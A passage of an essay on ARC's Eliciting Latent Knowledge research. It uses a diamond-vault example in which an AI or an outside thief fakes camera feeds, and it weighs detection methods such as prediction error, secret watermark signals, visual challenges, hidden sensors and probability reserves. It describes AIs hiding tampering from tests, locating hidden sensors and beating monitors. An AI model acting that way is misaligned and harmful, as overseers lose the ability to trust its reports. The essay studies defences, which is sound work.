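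A plan with 50 actions has about 10¹⁵ subsets, which is too many to try. But deleting one action at a time takes only 50 runs and would have exposed the cheap plan. The former ARC researcher who described the proposal in 2025 was not very worried about the number of subsets. He thought deleting actions at random, or adding noise to the AI's activations, was a promising line of research, but he could not see how it connected with ARC's work on explanations.

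Half-finished versions of some plans might be hard to find. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses the related idea of recognising hidden tampering by its similarity to visible tampering. It describes a hypothetical AI that begins by installing a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any one of those actions stops the AI, so a small change never produces visible tampering. The same device would defeat a test that deletes one action at a time. If the test deletes the device, the fake still runs in full, and if it deletes a later action, the AI stops before it can tamper. To make the sensors disagree, the owner would have to delete both the device and part of the fake. The Alignment Research Center suggests a chaotic environment as a more realistic version, where a change at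 step 17 alters what is possible at step 140.

Delegation causes a similar problem. If the AI hires one person to fake both cameras, deleting the hiring leaves both cameras free of tampering. ARC hoped to delete parts of the explanation instead of actions, for example deleting "she will fake the first camera" while keeping "she will fake the second". The former researcher never understood how this would work. A plan without tampering also depends on facts such as the constancy of gravity, and he had no idea whether the rest of the explanation would stay consistent with that fact deleted. If the predictor represents only that the footage will look right, its explanation has no separate parts for the two cameras.

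His objection about outsiders is the most important one here. Suppose a robber whom the predictor foresees plans to steal the diamond and fake both cameras. The AI responds with three actions: it locks the vault, protects the first camera and protects the second. This is exactly what the owner wants. The subsets of the plan give these forecasts:

| Actions kept | Diamond | First camera shows | Second camera shows |
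|---|---|---|---|
| Lock, with any camera protection | Safe | Diamond | Diamond |
| Protection of both cameras | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| Protection of the first camera only | Stolen | Empty pedestal | Diamond (fake) |
| Protection of the second camera only | Stolen | Diamond (fake) | Empty pedestal |
| None | Stolen | Diamond (fake) | Diamond (fake) |

The cameras disagree in two of the eight subsets, so the test flags an honest plan. ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no proposed solution in 2025. Roger and colleagues had much the same problem when they looked for evidence of botched tampering inside the predictor.

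Deleting the robber from the predictor's input as well does not help. The honest plan would then pass, because the diamond would be there in every subset, but so would a plan in which the AI lets the robber take the diamond and fakes the pictures from both cameras to hide the loss. With no robber in the input, the diamond stays on its pedestal, so the real and fake pictures agree.

Suppose the threat is instead the man in the van, and he uses a flaw in the camera software to get past the AI's protection. The predictor does not represent him, so it forecasts a diamond on both cameras for all eight subsets of actions, including the empty one. The test therefore raises no alarm about him when he takes the diamond, although it does raise one about the robber, whom the AI is keeping out.

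## What this limits for eliciting latent knowledge

A complete solution to ELK would not tell the owner about the man in the van either. If the owner asked a perfectly honest reporter on the night of the theft whether the diamond was in the vault, it would answer "yes". That answer would be false, but ELK only requires the reporter to convey what the predictive model represents, and the model does not represent the tampering.

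### What a solution promises

Christiano and colleagues define a solution to ELK relative to an "unaligned benchmark", which is the architecture, loss function and optimisation algorithm that somebody would use to train a capable model without considering honesty. Researchers must supply a modified architecture and a training procedure that needs about as much computation as the benchmark's. The new model must match the benchmark's speed and predictions, and must never give an answer A to a question Q when it unambiguously "knows" that another answer A′ is better.

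To show that a method fails, a critic must therefore establish that the model understands the question Q, that the answer A is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows A is wrong. On the night of the van, the critic can establish the first two but not the third. The predictor's internal state is the same that night as on a quiet evening, and the reporter works from that state, so it has to give the same answer on both. If the thief takes the diamond on 20 nights in 10,000, a reporter that always answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is still there is wrong 20 times, and one that always answers "no" is wrong 9,980 times.

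The promise probably also lets a reporter leave out small doubts. Model A from the earlier calculation, which has a rate for faked feeds, gives a 0.1 per cent chance that the diamond is gone. Its reporter could probably still answer a flat "yes" when asked whether the diamond is there, because the criteria for knowledge require A and A′ to be very different answers. Christiano and colleagues run into a related difficulty when they propose to penalise only answers that are unambiguously worse than an alternative. If the diamond stays put, a forecast that gave this a 10 per cent chance is not unambiguously worse than one that gave it 90 per cent. They address this by drawing many samples of what may have happened and having the reporter answer for each one. The reporter would then answer "gone" for about one in a thousand of model A's samples, but for none of model B's once the diamond had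 appeared on camera, because model B has no variable for fakes.

### Whether ignorance is a defect

One can reasonably reply that ELK was meant only to elicit what a model already knows. An unaligned system with the same predictor would lose the diamond too, so the owner is no worse off with an honest one. Christiano and colleagues make this comparison when discussing how ELK might guide a very powerful AI. They hope for good outcomes if the AI is as smart as its unaligned competitors, meets a minimum standard in reasoning about people, and answers honestly about the futures it predicts. If no AI can plan far enough ahead to gain lasting influence, they do not mind that theirs can't either.

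On this view, a model that fails to represent tampering lacks a capability, and developers have commercial reasons to fix that anyway. They have weaker reasons to make a model disclose what it knows, so research is needed on disclosure. The AI's own plans also seldom exploit a form of tampering that the predictor does not represent, which leaves tampering by outsiders as the main remaining threat.

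This defence works when the predictor's data contains evidence of the tampering that the predictor fails to use. If the footage shows a man with a crowbar and a photograph, and the predictor does not represent what the photograph is for, more training or a larger network may solve the problem. But only a new source of information could reveal the van.

The comparison with an equally able unaligned system also assumes that the owner's opponents have no advantage over the predictor. The thief may be less intelligent than the predictor but still know about a flaw he found himself. Another outsider might be an AI more capable than the predictor. Christiano and colleagues assume that it is relatively easy to keep people safe while an AI pursues complex plans. A strong enough outsider would make that assumption false even if ELK were solved.

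In practice, the owner may also trust an honest answer too much. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faked feeds conceal 120 thefts over 10,000 nights. The predictor represents 100 of these fakes but not the other 20. An inspector who visits every morning discovers 90 per cent of each kind of theft.

| Checks in use | Thefts that stay hidden |
|---|---|
| None | 120 |
| Morning inspection | 12 |
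| Honest reporter | 20 |
| Both | 2 |

The honest reporter is well worth having. But if an owner installs it and then dismisses the inspector, hidden thefts rise from 12 to 20. So the defence seems right about what ELK researchers have committed to do, but it gives the owner no reason to stop inspecting the pedestal.

### Attackers the AI can reason about only in the abstract

Christiano and colleagues discuss attackers because their version of ELK deliberately covers only questions that people already understand. Suppose Alice asks Bob for a random number and he says 7, partly because tiny machines in his brain have nudged a neuron. People expect no explanation beyond chance for such a choice, so an honest AI may call it chance. But suppose the machines had instead replaced the part of his brain that recalls facts, and he named Paris as the capital of France. The AI could not then truthfully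 say that he was repeating what he learned at school.

An attacker could exploit what the narrow version leaves out. In one example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips carefully picks a ten-second advertisement. Five years later, a man who saw it decides to devote himself to making paperclips, and he can look back over those years without finding anything wrong.

The proposed defence is to compare many possible futures. Beforehand, the man had no strong preference about which advertisement he saw. In almost all the futures that follow from the different advertisements, he places little value on paperclips, and only the version of him who saw this particular advertisement disagrees. The AI can discount that version's opinion without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that anyone manipulated him.

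To make the comparison, the AI has to consider what the marketer might have done instead. This is fairly easy for the AI's own actions if it chooses among them by predicting the result of each. It is much harder for another agent's actions, because the AI may have predicted only the outcome of that agent weighing its options. Christiano and colleagues think the AI must in some sense be reasoning about the alternatives, but that extracting its answers may take a step beyond ELK. They find it fairly plausible that this problem will remain open for their wider plan after someone solves the narrow version of ELK.

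An AI that is unaware of the marketer cannot make the comparison. If an AI can reason about him only abstractly, Christiano and colleagues hope that it will predict the alternatives with the same reasoning it uses to predict the outcome. For example, it might reason that because the marketer is clever and wants paperclips, the man will come to want paperclips. By the same reasoning, if the marketer had wanted staples, the man would have come to want staples. The man's opinion therefore depends on the marketer's aim, which is a good reason to distrust it. Christiano and colleagues call this hope plausible but far from certain.

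Model A could likewise infer that the diamond may be on screen because a thief wanted it there. But it gives that possibility much weight only after a warning such as a cut fence, and the man in the van chooses evenings without one. Model B does not represent thieves who fake camera feeds, so it has no alternative explanations to compare.

Comparing futures can also mislead. Suppose people stay sane only in the atmosphere they are used to, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad without obvious symptoms. An AI that averaged over many mixtures would treat madness as the normal result. Christiano and colleagues would let the AI depart from the average when it has an argument for doing so, for example that one mixture is closest to the conditions people have always lived in. They warn against favouring an outcome just because it is the default, since adversaries may have arranged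 the default. That warning applies to the vault, where the thief's footage matches the default prediction.

### Trusted data with tampering in it

MAD has a similar problem with the data that define what is normal. The Alignment Research Center's 2022 post first assumes that the training set contains no tampering, then allows bad reasons to make up a share smaller than ε. The post also notes that the normal explanation π may include tampering even if the trusted set contains none, because the model may assign tampering some probability.

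The opposite happens with the man in the van. Suppose the trusted set D covers 10,000 nights and ε is 0.1 per cent, which allows for 10 bad nights, but he visited on 50. The model processed those nights as quiet evenings, so π includes them all under "nobody came in". Tampering therefore accounts for none of π, although it happened on 0.5 per cent of the nights. The assumption holds for the model's mechanisms, but tampering at the vault was five times as frequent as ε allows. An owner could study every step of π without discovering this.

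If the AI plans to hang a photograph in front of the lens, the detector can still flag it, because that mechanism contributes less than ε to π. But a pass is weaker evidence of a diamond than the owner thought. It means that the model forecasts a diamond for the same reasons as on the trusted nights, and the diamond was there on 99.5 per cent of those nights, not on at least 99.9 per cent as the owner believed.

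A better predictor could make the problem worse. Suppose the thief's footage has a faint flicker, and a new predictor learns to forecast it by representing what he does. π then contains a tampering reason that accounts for 0.5 per cent of the effect. ARC's cautious rule requires a set of reasons that accounts for 99.9 per cent, which no set can reach without the tampering reason. Every set that meets this threshold on D therefore includes tampering, so the detector treats this kind of theft as normal and passes the next faked feed.

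The owner could guard against this by raising ε to 1 per cent. The rule would then flag any night that depended on an honest mechanism with a share below 1 per cent, such as a rarely used defence. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes an extreme case of this problem, in which a billion equally important kinds of object permanence keep the picture steady and ε is one in a billion. The rule cannot distinguish any one of these kinds from tampering. ARC considers these false alarms mild, and suggests making ε smaller or having the AI choose plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons. But a smaller ε is only safe if the trusted set is cleaner, and the owner cannot tell from π whether it is.

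### Labels that count against an honest reporter

A reporter is trained on people's labels, and tampering can make those labels conflict with what the predictor represents. The clearest case is a training strategy in which Christiano and colleagues imagine a human operator who tries to fool coworkers and also supplies the true answers. Using the operator's answers is meant to rule out a reporter that only computes what a viewer would believe.

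Suppose the operator tampers on 1,000 evenings. Viewers miss the tampering on 400 of them, and the predictor misses it on 30. A reporter that imitates a viewer gets 400 answers wrong, while the direct translator gets 30 wrong, so training strongly favours the direct translator in this example. Training still penalises it for those 30 answers, even though it translated the predictor's beliefs faithfully. Christiano and colleagues accept this because the strategy at least avoids penalising the direct translator unnecessarily.

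Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is a reporter that still uses human concepts but searches more thoroughly. While an ordinary viewer checks three of the hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software, this reporter in effect checks them all and finds the one the operator used. Perfect inference would eliminate its mistakes on these evenings but take far too much computation, so they assume the reporter does the best it can.

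They argue that such a reporter errs only where the predictor also fails to detect the tampering. If the predictor identified the operator's vulnerability, a best effort at reasoning in human terms should identify it too. The reporter's mistakes therefore all fall among the 30 evenings on which the direct translator is also wrong, so no label favours the direct translator. The reporter could even make fewer mistakes, 25 instead of 30, if reasoning in human terms exposes five tricks that the predictor missed. Tricks that the predictor misses while still forecasting the footage correctly only add to the direct translator's errors.

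The two reporters give different answers after training. Suppose the AI finds an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands. The predictor represents the attack, so the direct translator reports it. The rival checks everything a person could have thought of, finds nothing wrong, and answers that all is well. In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues consider what the rival might be simulating at that point. A human operator who carried out this attack would probably have stumbled on it by luck, and would be as surprised as anyone watching. They admit that this is not the most likely explanation of such a plan. A more likely one may be that somebody has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI has taken over.

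Outsiders can distort the labels too, because they may fool the person who does the labelling. What this does to the direct translator depends on whether they fool the predictor as well:

| Who misses the theft | Label | Direct translator's answer | Effect in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor only | Gone | There | Penalty |
| Labeller only | There | Gone | Penalty |
| Both | There | There | None |

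The man in the van belongs in the last row. His visits create no conflict between the label and the predictor, so they don't push training away from the direct translator. Training also rewards the direct translator for false answers during these visits.

Christiano and colleagues suggest several ways to cope with bad labels. If a reporter needs 10,000 examples to learn, they expect it to tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. An AI critic could point out how a labeller might be wrong. This should help in the second row, because the model knows about the theft there, but it cannot help in the third. Developers could also look for the few examples that do most to steer training towards the wrong reporter, and discard them or relabel them more carefully.

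That last suggestion needs some caution in the first row, where the label is right and the predictor is wrong. Discarding the example would protect the direct translator but also lose evidence of a trick that the predictor does not represent. If developers remove such an example from the reporter's training data, it would help to add it to the predictor's.

### Whether an unforeseen outsider can be in the description

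ARC has since moved from asking questions towards estimating how a model will behave. *Returning to ARC* describes a plan to explain mechanistically why a network behaves as it does in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and use the prediction to define a better loss. Christiano gives the most ambitious version about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before AI makes the researchers' work obsolete.

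*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, in which one Alignment Research Center researcher speaks for himself, gives more detail. The plan needs an estimator that calculates the probability of a catastrophe from the model's weights and a description of the inputs it will receive. In simplified form,

P(catastrophe) = E[C(M(x))],

where x is an input from the described distribution, M(x) is what the model does with it, and C is 1 if the result is catastrophic and 0 if not. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably low. Testing finds a rare failure only if the failure turns up in a test, whereas this estimator is meant to anticipate failures that nobody has ever observed.

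The estimator is supposed to receive every fact the model learns in training, such as that a certain refrigerant would destroy the ozone layer. It should therefore catch a dangerous plan that relies on science unknown to humans. But as with ELK, the standard is what the model has learned, and the model has not learned about the flaw in the camera.

The description of the inputs would have to account for the outsider. ARC would learn that description from samples, although it refuses to judge the model from samples. Somebody has to measure how often people ask for help with homework, for example, because no analysis of a network can reveal it. The post's justification for the difference is that training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised nature's parameters. A footnote makes an exception for data poisoning, which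 means deliberately corrupting the training data.

The man in the van falls under that exception, because faked feeds lower the theft rate the camera shows, from 1 to 0.9 per cent in the earlier example. The statistical error on that figure is about 0.03 percentage points after 100,000 nights and about 0.01 after a million. The extra data make the owner more confident in a rate that is 0.1 percentage points too low.

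An estimate of how often the model fails can also be too low if an outsider chooses inputs to make it fail. Suppose one input in a billion causes a failure. If ordinary users send inputs at random from the described distribution, the estimate of one in a billion is right. But if one user in a million is an attacker who can find that input, failures are about a thousand times more common. The description of the distribution has to include people who search for the worst input and how good they are at finding it.

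The owner could still account for a thief whose methods nobody can foresee by adding to the description that, on 0.1 per cent of nights, somebody takes the diamond and every sensor shows what it would have shown without the theft. This requires C to depend on the state of the vault as well as on the model's output, and the post allows that. No model could then bring the estimate below 0.1 per cent unless the description also included something that would stop such a thief. Suppose it said that moving the diamond each night to one of ten vaults, chosen at random, would prevent nine in ten of these thefts. Training against the estimate would then favour a model that moved the diamond, and the risk from this thief would fall to 0.01 per cent even though nobody knew how he worked.

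The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is some way from doing calculations of this kind. The post reports that ARC has spent very little time on real data, though the problem has recently become a series of specific technical questions. ARC's best-developed methods estimate the average output of randomly generated networks on random inputs, and it has launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve them. Even with a finished estimator, whoever wrote the description would have to supply the 0.1 per cent and nine-in-ten figures, because the model's weights contain no evidence for either. The owner would have to find that evidence in the vault.

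## Ways to catch tampering that the model cannot foresee

To catch the man in the van, the owner needs to observe something that his visit changes and that the predictor's input x does not determine. The owner can get this evidence from the camera feed, a random challenge to the camera, or a look at the pedestal. A second predictor or a reserve of probability mostly cannot provide it, although both have other uses.

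### Comparing the forecast with the feed

The sensor feed is the easiest of these to check. A predictor with no variable for tampering still forecasts what the feed will show, so a fake that differs from the forecast, like the photograph with the stopped clock, produces a prediction error.

Control engineers use alarms of this kind to protect industrial plant. A common one is the χ² (chi-square) detector, which Liu, Mo and Johansson describe in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, a survey. At each step i, a filter forecasts the readings of m sensors, and zᵢ is the difference between the actual readings and the forecast. The detector computes

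g = Σ zᵢᵀ R⁻¹ zᵢ

over the last N steps, where R is the covariance of the errors in normal operation. With one sensor, each term is the squared error divided by its usual variance. In normal operation g averages mN. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold, which the engineers choose according to how many false alarms they can tolerate.

An alarm shows only that the feed did not match the forecast, and a moth on the lens can cause one too. The more serious weakness is that a replayed recording of normal operation usually does match the forecast. The filter keeps a running estimate of the plant's state and corrects it with every reading. When a replay starts, this estimate differs from the one the filter held at the same point in the original recording, but the gap shrinks with each step. If each step halves the gap, less than a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. From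 then on the filter makes the same ordinary errors it made during the original recording.

The detection rate therefore converges to the false alarm rate, as Liu and colleagues report. A check on the predictor's internals fails because of the same equality. If the gap grows at each step instead of shrinking, the detection rate converges to one.

*A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (Chen, Cecilia and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a class of nonlinear systems. In these systems too, the alarm may go off only in the moments just after the replay begins. If the plant runs in cycles, an attacker can avoid even that alarm by waiting until the start of the recording matches the current readings. Engineers could design a filter whose gap grows, but an attacker might then destabilise the plant just by replaying old data.

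### A secret signal in the controls

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a way to detect replayed sensor recordings, which engineers now call physical watermarking. The controller adds a small random signal to its commands and checks whether the sensor readings respond to it. A recording fails the check because it shows the response to an earlier signal. In a *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli compared the attack to intruders replaying security videos.

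*On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes a simple version of the test. For a plant with one sensor and one control, let zₜ be the reading at time t, uₜ the ordinary command and eₜ the secret signal. The number a describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, and b is the effect of the control. The residual is

rₜ₊₁ = zₜ₊₁ − azₜ − b(uₜ + eₜ).

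If the readings are genuine, everything in the residual cancels except a random disturbance, which is uncorrelated with the signal eₜ. In a replay, both readings come from an earlier day and contain nothing to cancel −beₜ, so the residual is correlated with today's signal, which is available to the controller but not to the attacker. The test does not require knowing how the attacker got into the system.

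The signal also disturbs the plant. Engineers often score a controller by a cost J, which adds up squared departures from the target and squared control effort. With one control, Mo and Sinopoli's theorem says that a signal of variance q raises this cost by

ΔJ = (v + b²s)q,

where v is the weight on control effort and s measures the long-run cost of displacing the state. During a replay, the average squared error, in units of its normal variance R, rises from 1 to

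1 + 2b²q / ((1 − ρ²)R).

The factor of 2 arises because the recording lacks today's signal and contains an old one. Both the loss of control performance and the rise in the error are proportional to q. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) describes the trade as improving the probability of detection by conceding control performance.

In an invented example, b and R are 1, ρ is 0.5, and the detector sums 100 readings and has a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

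| Signal variance q | Added cost | Average squared error in a replay | Replays caught in one window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 0.15 | 0.15(v + s) | 1.4 | about 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.30(v + s) | 1.8 | about 96% |

If there are several controls, the owner can also choose which to disturb. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that one of the best signals puts all its noise into a single fixed combination of the controls.

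The signal must not repeat, because if it did, a recording made exactly one period earlier would contain the right response. Chen and colleagues suggest using a sequence of coin tosses or the output of a chaotic system.

### A simulated robot arm

The formulas above assume the engineers know the plant's equations, but nobody has such equations for a video of a room. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with a learned image predictor. In the paper's simulation, a robot arm reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. The attacker replaces the robot's camera feed with old footage, so the images guiding the robot no longer show where the person's arm is.

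A network compresses each image into 64 numbers. A second network uses the commands, including the secret signal, to predict how those numbers will change over the next four steps. The detector compares the prediction with the images that arrive and updates its estimated probability of an attack.

The researchers trained both networks on honest footage only, without replays. This makes the experiment a fair test of whether a challenge can expose tampering that the predictor had no chance to learn. They did use replays to train a separate part that adjusts the strength of the signal, an idea adapted from *DynaMark* (2025).

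The detector caught none of 30 replays without the secret signal and 29 of 30 with it, the latter with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, the alarm went off before the replay began. But with the signal on, the detector also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 episodes without tampering, compared with none when the signal was off.

That false alarm rate is high for a vault where tampering is rare. If each of the owner's 10,000 nights were one such episode, with replays on 20 of them, the detector would raise about 2,015 alarms and only 19 would be real. The chance of a replay after an alarm would be about 1 per cent, which is still about five times the base rate, whereas an alarm from a check on the predictor's internals would leave the chance unchanged. Thirty episodes are also too few to measure the false alarm rate well, and the researchers have not yet tried the method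 on a physical robot.

### A lamp in the vault

The owner could use the same idea by putting a lamp in the camera's view and switching it on or off every second according to a coin toss. An untampered feed shows the lamp following the tosses. A recording from another night shows that night's sequence, which has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of matching 20 new tosses.

Call the sequence of tosses c and the feed y. Bayes' rule now gives

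odds of a replay after seeing y = odds before × P(y | c, T = 1) / P(y | c, T = 0).

To someone who did not know c, the recording would seem as likely as a live feed, so the fraction would be 1. For someone who knows c, a matching feed is about a million times less likely under a replay, so the odds of a replay fall from 20 in 9,980 to about 2 in a billion. The predictor must forecast how the room looks with the lamp on and off, but it does not need a variable for the thief.

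Switching the lamp on and off would have been a routine version of the test that an operator at Natanz had no particular reason to try. But it works only against a thief who plays a recording chosen in advance. Valente and Cárdenas point out in *Using Visual Challenges to Verify the Integrity of Security Cameras* that a thief could save one picture with the light on and one with it off, then show whichever matches the lamp. They propose a screen that displays a long random string and changes it every few seconds, so that no thief could record every possible picture beforehand.

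The method was tested with an ordinary surveillance camera. When the screen showed plain text, software usually read about 89 per cent of the characters correctly. In a replay, the match with the expected string fell to under 4 per cent. The test also used QR codes, which the software sometimes could not read. To avoid false alarms, the verifier ignored up to three unreadable codes in a row. An attacker who knows this can blank out three codes and gain about nine seconds. The owner could cut that to about two seconds by changing the code every second and allowing only two failures.

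A stronger attacker copies the live screen from the current picture and pastes it into old footage. In a demonstration on one forged image, a forensic tool revealed the pasted area. Valente and Cárdenas also argued in 2015 that hiding such traces takes so much computation that a forger might not finish before the next challenge, though this argument weakens as computers get faster.

A challenge that affects the whole picture is harder to paste in. In *Noise-Coded Illumination for Forensic and Photometric Video Analysis*, Michael, Hao and colleagues (2025) add faint, noise-like variations to the lighting of a scene. Someone who knows the code can use any video of the scene to recover an image of how the scene looks under the coded light alone. A forger has to make this hidden image agree with the visible one. Abe Davis, one of the researchers, is quoted on the website Refractor as saying that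 if there are several coded lights, a forger who learns the codes must fake an image for each light, and all the fakes must agree.

The thief would therefore have to calculate, in real time, how every coded light falls on the pedestal and reflects off the diamond. This is difficult, but a thief who can read the challenge and produce the right response fast enough will pass. Parameshwaran et al. and Chen et al. both assume that the attacker cannot see the secret signal. Liu et al. mention a more capable class of attackers, "cyber-physical adversaries", who evade the original scheme.

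If the owner suspects the AI itself, the AI must not have access to the coin either, because an AI that knows the next toss can include the correct flash in its fake. In Valente and Cárdenas's design, the owner has to trust only the device that generates and checks the challenges, plus a stored log if someone later examines old footage.

A challenge also tests only whether the camera is responding to the room. If the thief leaves a glass replica on the pedestal, the lamp lights the replica and the feed passes the test. A photograph in front of the lens may also brighten with the lamp, although its shadows will not move as they should.

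### More sensors and a look at the pedestal

Additional sensors can reveal what is on the pedestal if the theft changes their readings and faking the camera feed does not. A scale under the diamond would work, as would a second camera on a separate cable. *SurFi* (2019) uses ordinary Wi-Fi signals to detect looped camera footage in real time. People moving around a room disturb these signals, so the signals still record a thief's movements if the thief controls only the camera.

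A thief who knows about a sensor can prepare a fake for it, so hidden sensors are more useful. If the owner hides a plate in one of ten places at random, and the thief can defeat it in only three of them without searching, the plate should catch him 70 per cent of the time. It may never catch him if he can search the room first.

In *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, the Alignment Research Center considers a related idea, in which developers train the predictor on one set of sensors and show a second, hidden set only to the people who label the reporter's training data. It objects that a capable AI might work out where the hidden sensors are and predict their readings too. The reporter could then learn to say what a person would conclude from all the sensors, which may still be false. This objection is serious if the goal is an honest reporter, but it matters less for the man in the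 van, because a real plate would catch him unless he faked it.

Another proposal is to train a model to predict what any sensor would show if somebody installed it, so that the owner could have the benefit of many sensors without buying them. But the model would compute these readings from the same input x, so on the night of the van it would predict a normal weight on the plate, and the owner would need an actual plate to detect that the weight had gone.

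ARC also warns that no possible sensor would reveal some kinds of tampering. In its example, an AI covertly builds an army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with replicas. If someone breaks an egg to test whether it is real, the machines make the sound of the shell cracking and produce a yolk in time. In a less far-fetched case, an AI might search for sensors and tamper with any it finds. ARC says such cases are possible but does not estimate how likely they are. They are why Christiano and colleagues regard success with many sensors as "at best an empirical contingency".

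The most direct check is to have somebody open the vault and test the diamond. An inspector who brings his own instruments does not rely on the camera, its software or the predictor. The thief must then deceive him with a replica, bribe him or tamper with his instruments.

Inspection is slow to catch tampering, however. If the owner rolls a ten-sided die each morning and inspects on a 1, the thief can't plan around the schedule, but a theft will on average go unnoticed until the tenth morning. That delay may be acceptable for a diamond that the police can recover, but inspection doesn't help where a single undetected failure does permanent damage.

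The owner might ask another AI to design a better test, but ARC points out that the proposed experiment could itself involve tampering and produce alarming evidence in a vault where nothing was wrong. The owner could insist on experiments that a person fully understands, but these might be too simple to expose a very capable forger.

### A second predictor

A second predictor can use patterns learned from different training data. For example, a camera manufacturer might have a model trained on thousands of reported break-ins. If a row of dead pixels appeared on the afternoon before the theft, that model might detect that someone was testing access to the camera, even if the owner's predictor made no use of the pixels.

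Comparing the two forecasts could still miss the fake, because a predictor that foresees both the theft and the fake makes the same forecast as one that foresees neither. The owner would then have to compare the predictors' estimates of whether the diamond is still in the room, or check the internals of both. A second predictor that foresees the theft but not the fake can be more useful, even though it is less complete and its forecast of the feed is wrong. It will forecast an empty pedestal, and the disagreement between the forecasts will alert the owner.

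The benefit depends on how much the two models' misses overlap. In the earlier example of 120 faked feeds, the predictor represented 100 and missed 20. If a second predictor also missed 20, independently of the first, about 3 fakes would escape both. But fakes that leave no trace in the input escape every predictor that receives that input. If 12 of the first predictor's 20 misses are of this kind, at least 12 fakes will escape both, however differently the two were trained, so multiplying the two miss rates would make an owner far too confident.

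The man in the van is among those 12. The independence argument also applies to two predictors, because their combined activations are still a function of x. The owner could give the second predictor another input, such as footage from the street, and it might then detect the van. The street camera would be providing the missing information, and the second predictor would be interpreting it.

The second model also costs money to train and run, and someone has to investigate when the two models disagree for innocent reasons. The expense may be well worth it to guard against known tricks that are missing from one developer's data. A second model offers much less protection against a flaw that only the thief has discovered.

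### Keeping some probability in reserve

The owner can also admit that the model may be missing something. Let p be the model's probability that the diamond is gone once a diamond has appeared on camera. The owner sets aside a probability h for the case in which some cause outside the model has removed the diamond and left the feed looking normal. The corrected probability is

P(gone) = h + (1 − h)p.

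With h at 0.2 per cent, the two models from the earlier example give the following results.

| Model and night | Model's own estimate | With the reserve |
|---|---|---|
| B, quiet night, no van | 0% | 0.2% |
| B, quiet night, van outside | 0% | 0.2% |
| A, quiet night, no van | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A, quiet night, van outside | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| A, after a cut fence | 9.1% | 9.3% |

The reserve lowers the owner's confidence by the same amount whether or not the van is outside. With it, an owner who uses model B can correctly expect about 20 hidden thefts over 10,000 quiet nights, but can't use it to identify those nights.

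This can still improve decisions, because the owner can abstain from relying on the model when the stakes are high. If an inspection costs $500 and relying on a wrong answer would cost $50,000, the expected loss at a probability of 0.2 per cent is $100, so the owner should skip the inspection. Before selling the diamond under a contract that would cost $1 million to break, the expected loss is $2,000, so the owner should abstain and send for the inspector. Over 100 such sales, the inspector should find about 0.2 hidden thefts on average.

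The reserve also lets other evidence, such as a failed challenge, raise model B's estimate, which would otherwise stay at zero. Parameshwaran and colleagues started their detector with a 1 per cent probability of attack and used the secret signal to provide evidence that could raise it. Without the signal, the probability never reached the alarm threshold in any of the 30 replays, so the reserve alone detected none of them.

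Tests of their robot also show that abstention can work once there is evidence of tampering. In a separate test with the signal on, the robot came within 3 centimetres of the person's arm in 20 of 30 replays. It never came that close when the researchers made it stop after the estimated probability of attack had stayed above 90 per cent for a set time. Two of the 30 stops happened before the replay had begun, so the rule sometimes interrupted normal operation.

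The owner has to estimate h from evidence outside the model. If 1,500 inspections on randomly chosen nights find no hidden theft, the owner can be about 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.2 per cent. That bound applies to future nights only if thieves visit no more often than before, and a newly discovered flaw could suddenly change the rate. Abstention also lets a saboteur stop the owner's business without stealing anything, by triggering enough alarms.

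### The five methods compared

| Method | New information | Cost | Attacker who defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | The feed that actually arrives | Alarms on harmless surprises | One whose fake matches the forecast |
| Random challenge | The room's response to a signal that nobody could predict | Worse control or extra equipment, and false alarms | One who reads the challenge and synthesises the response in time, or leaves a replica that responds correctly |
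| More sensors and inspection | Other effects of the theft, or the pedestal itself | Equipment, staff and delay | One who fakes every sensor and deceives the inspector |
| Second predictor | What a model learned from different data | Another model, and disagreements to investigate | One whose trick neither model represents |
| Reserve and abstention | None about the particular night | Inspections or lost business on honest nights | One who strikes when the stakes look too low to inspect, or who only wants to stop the owner's work |
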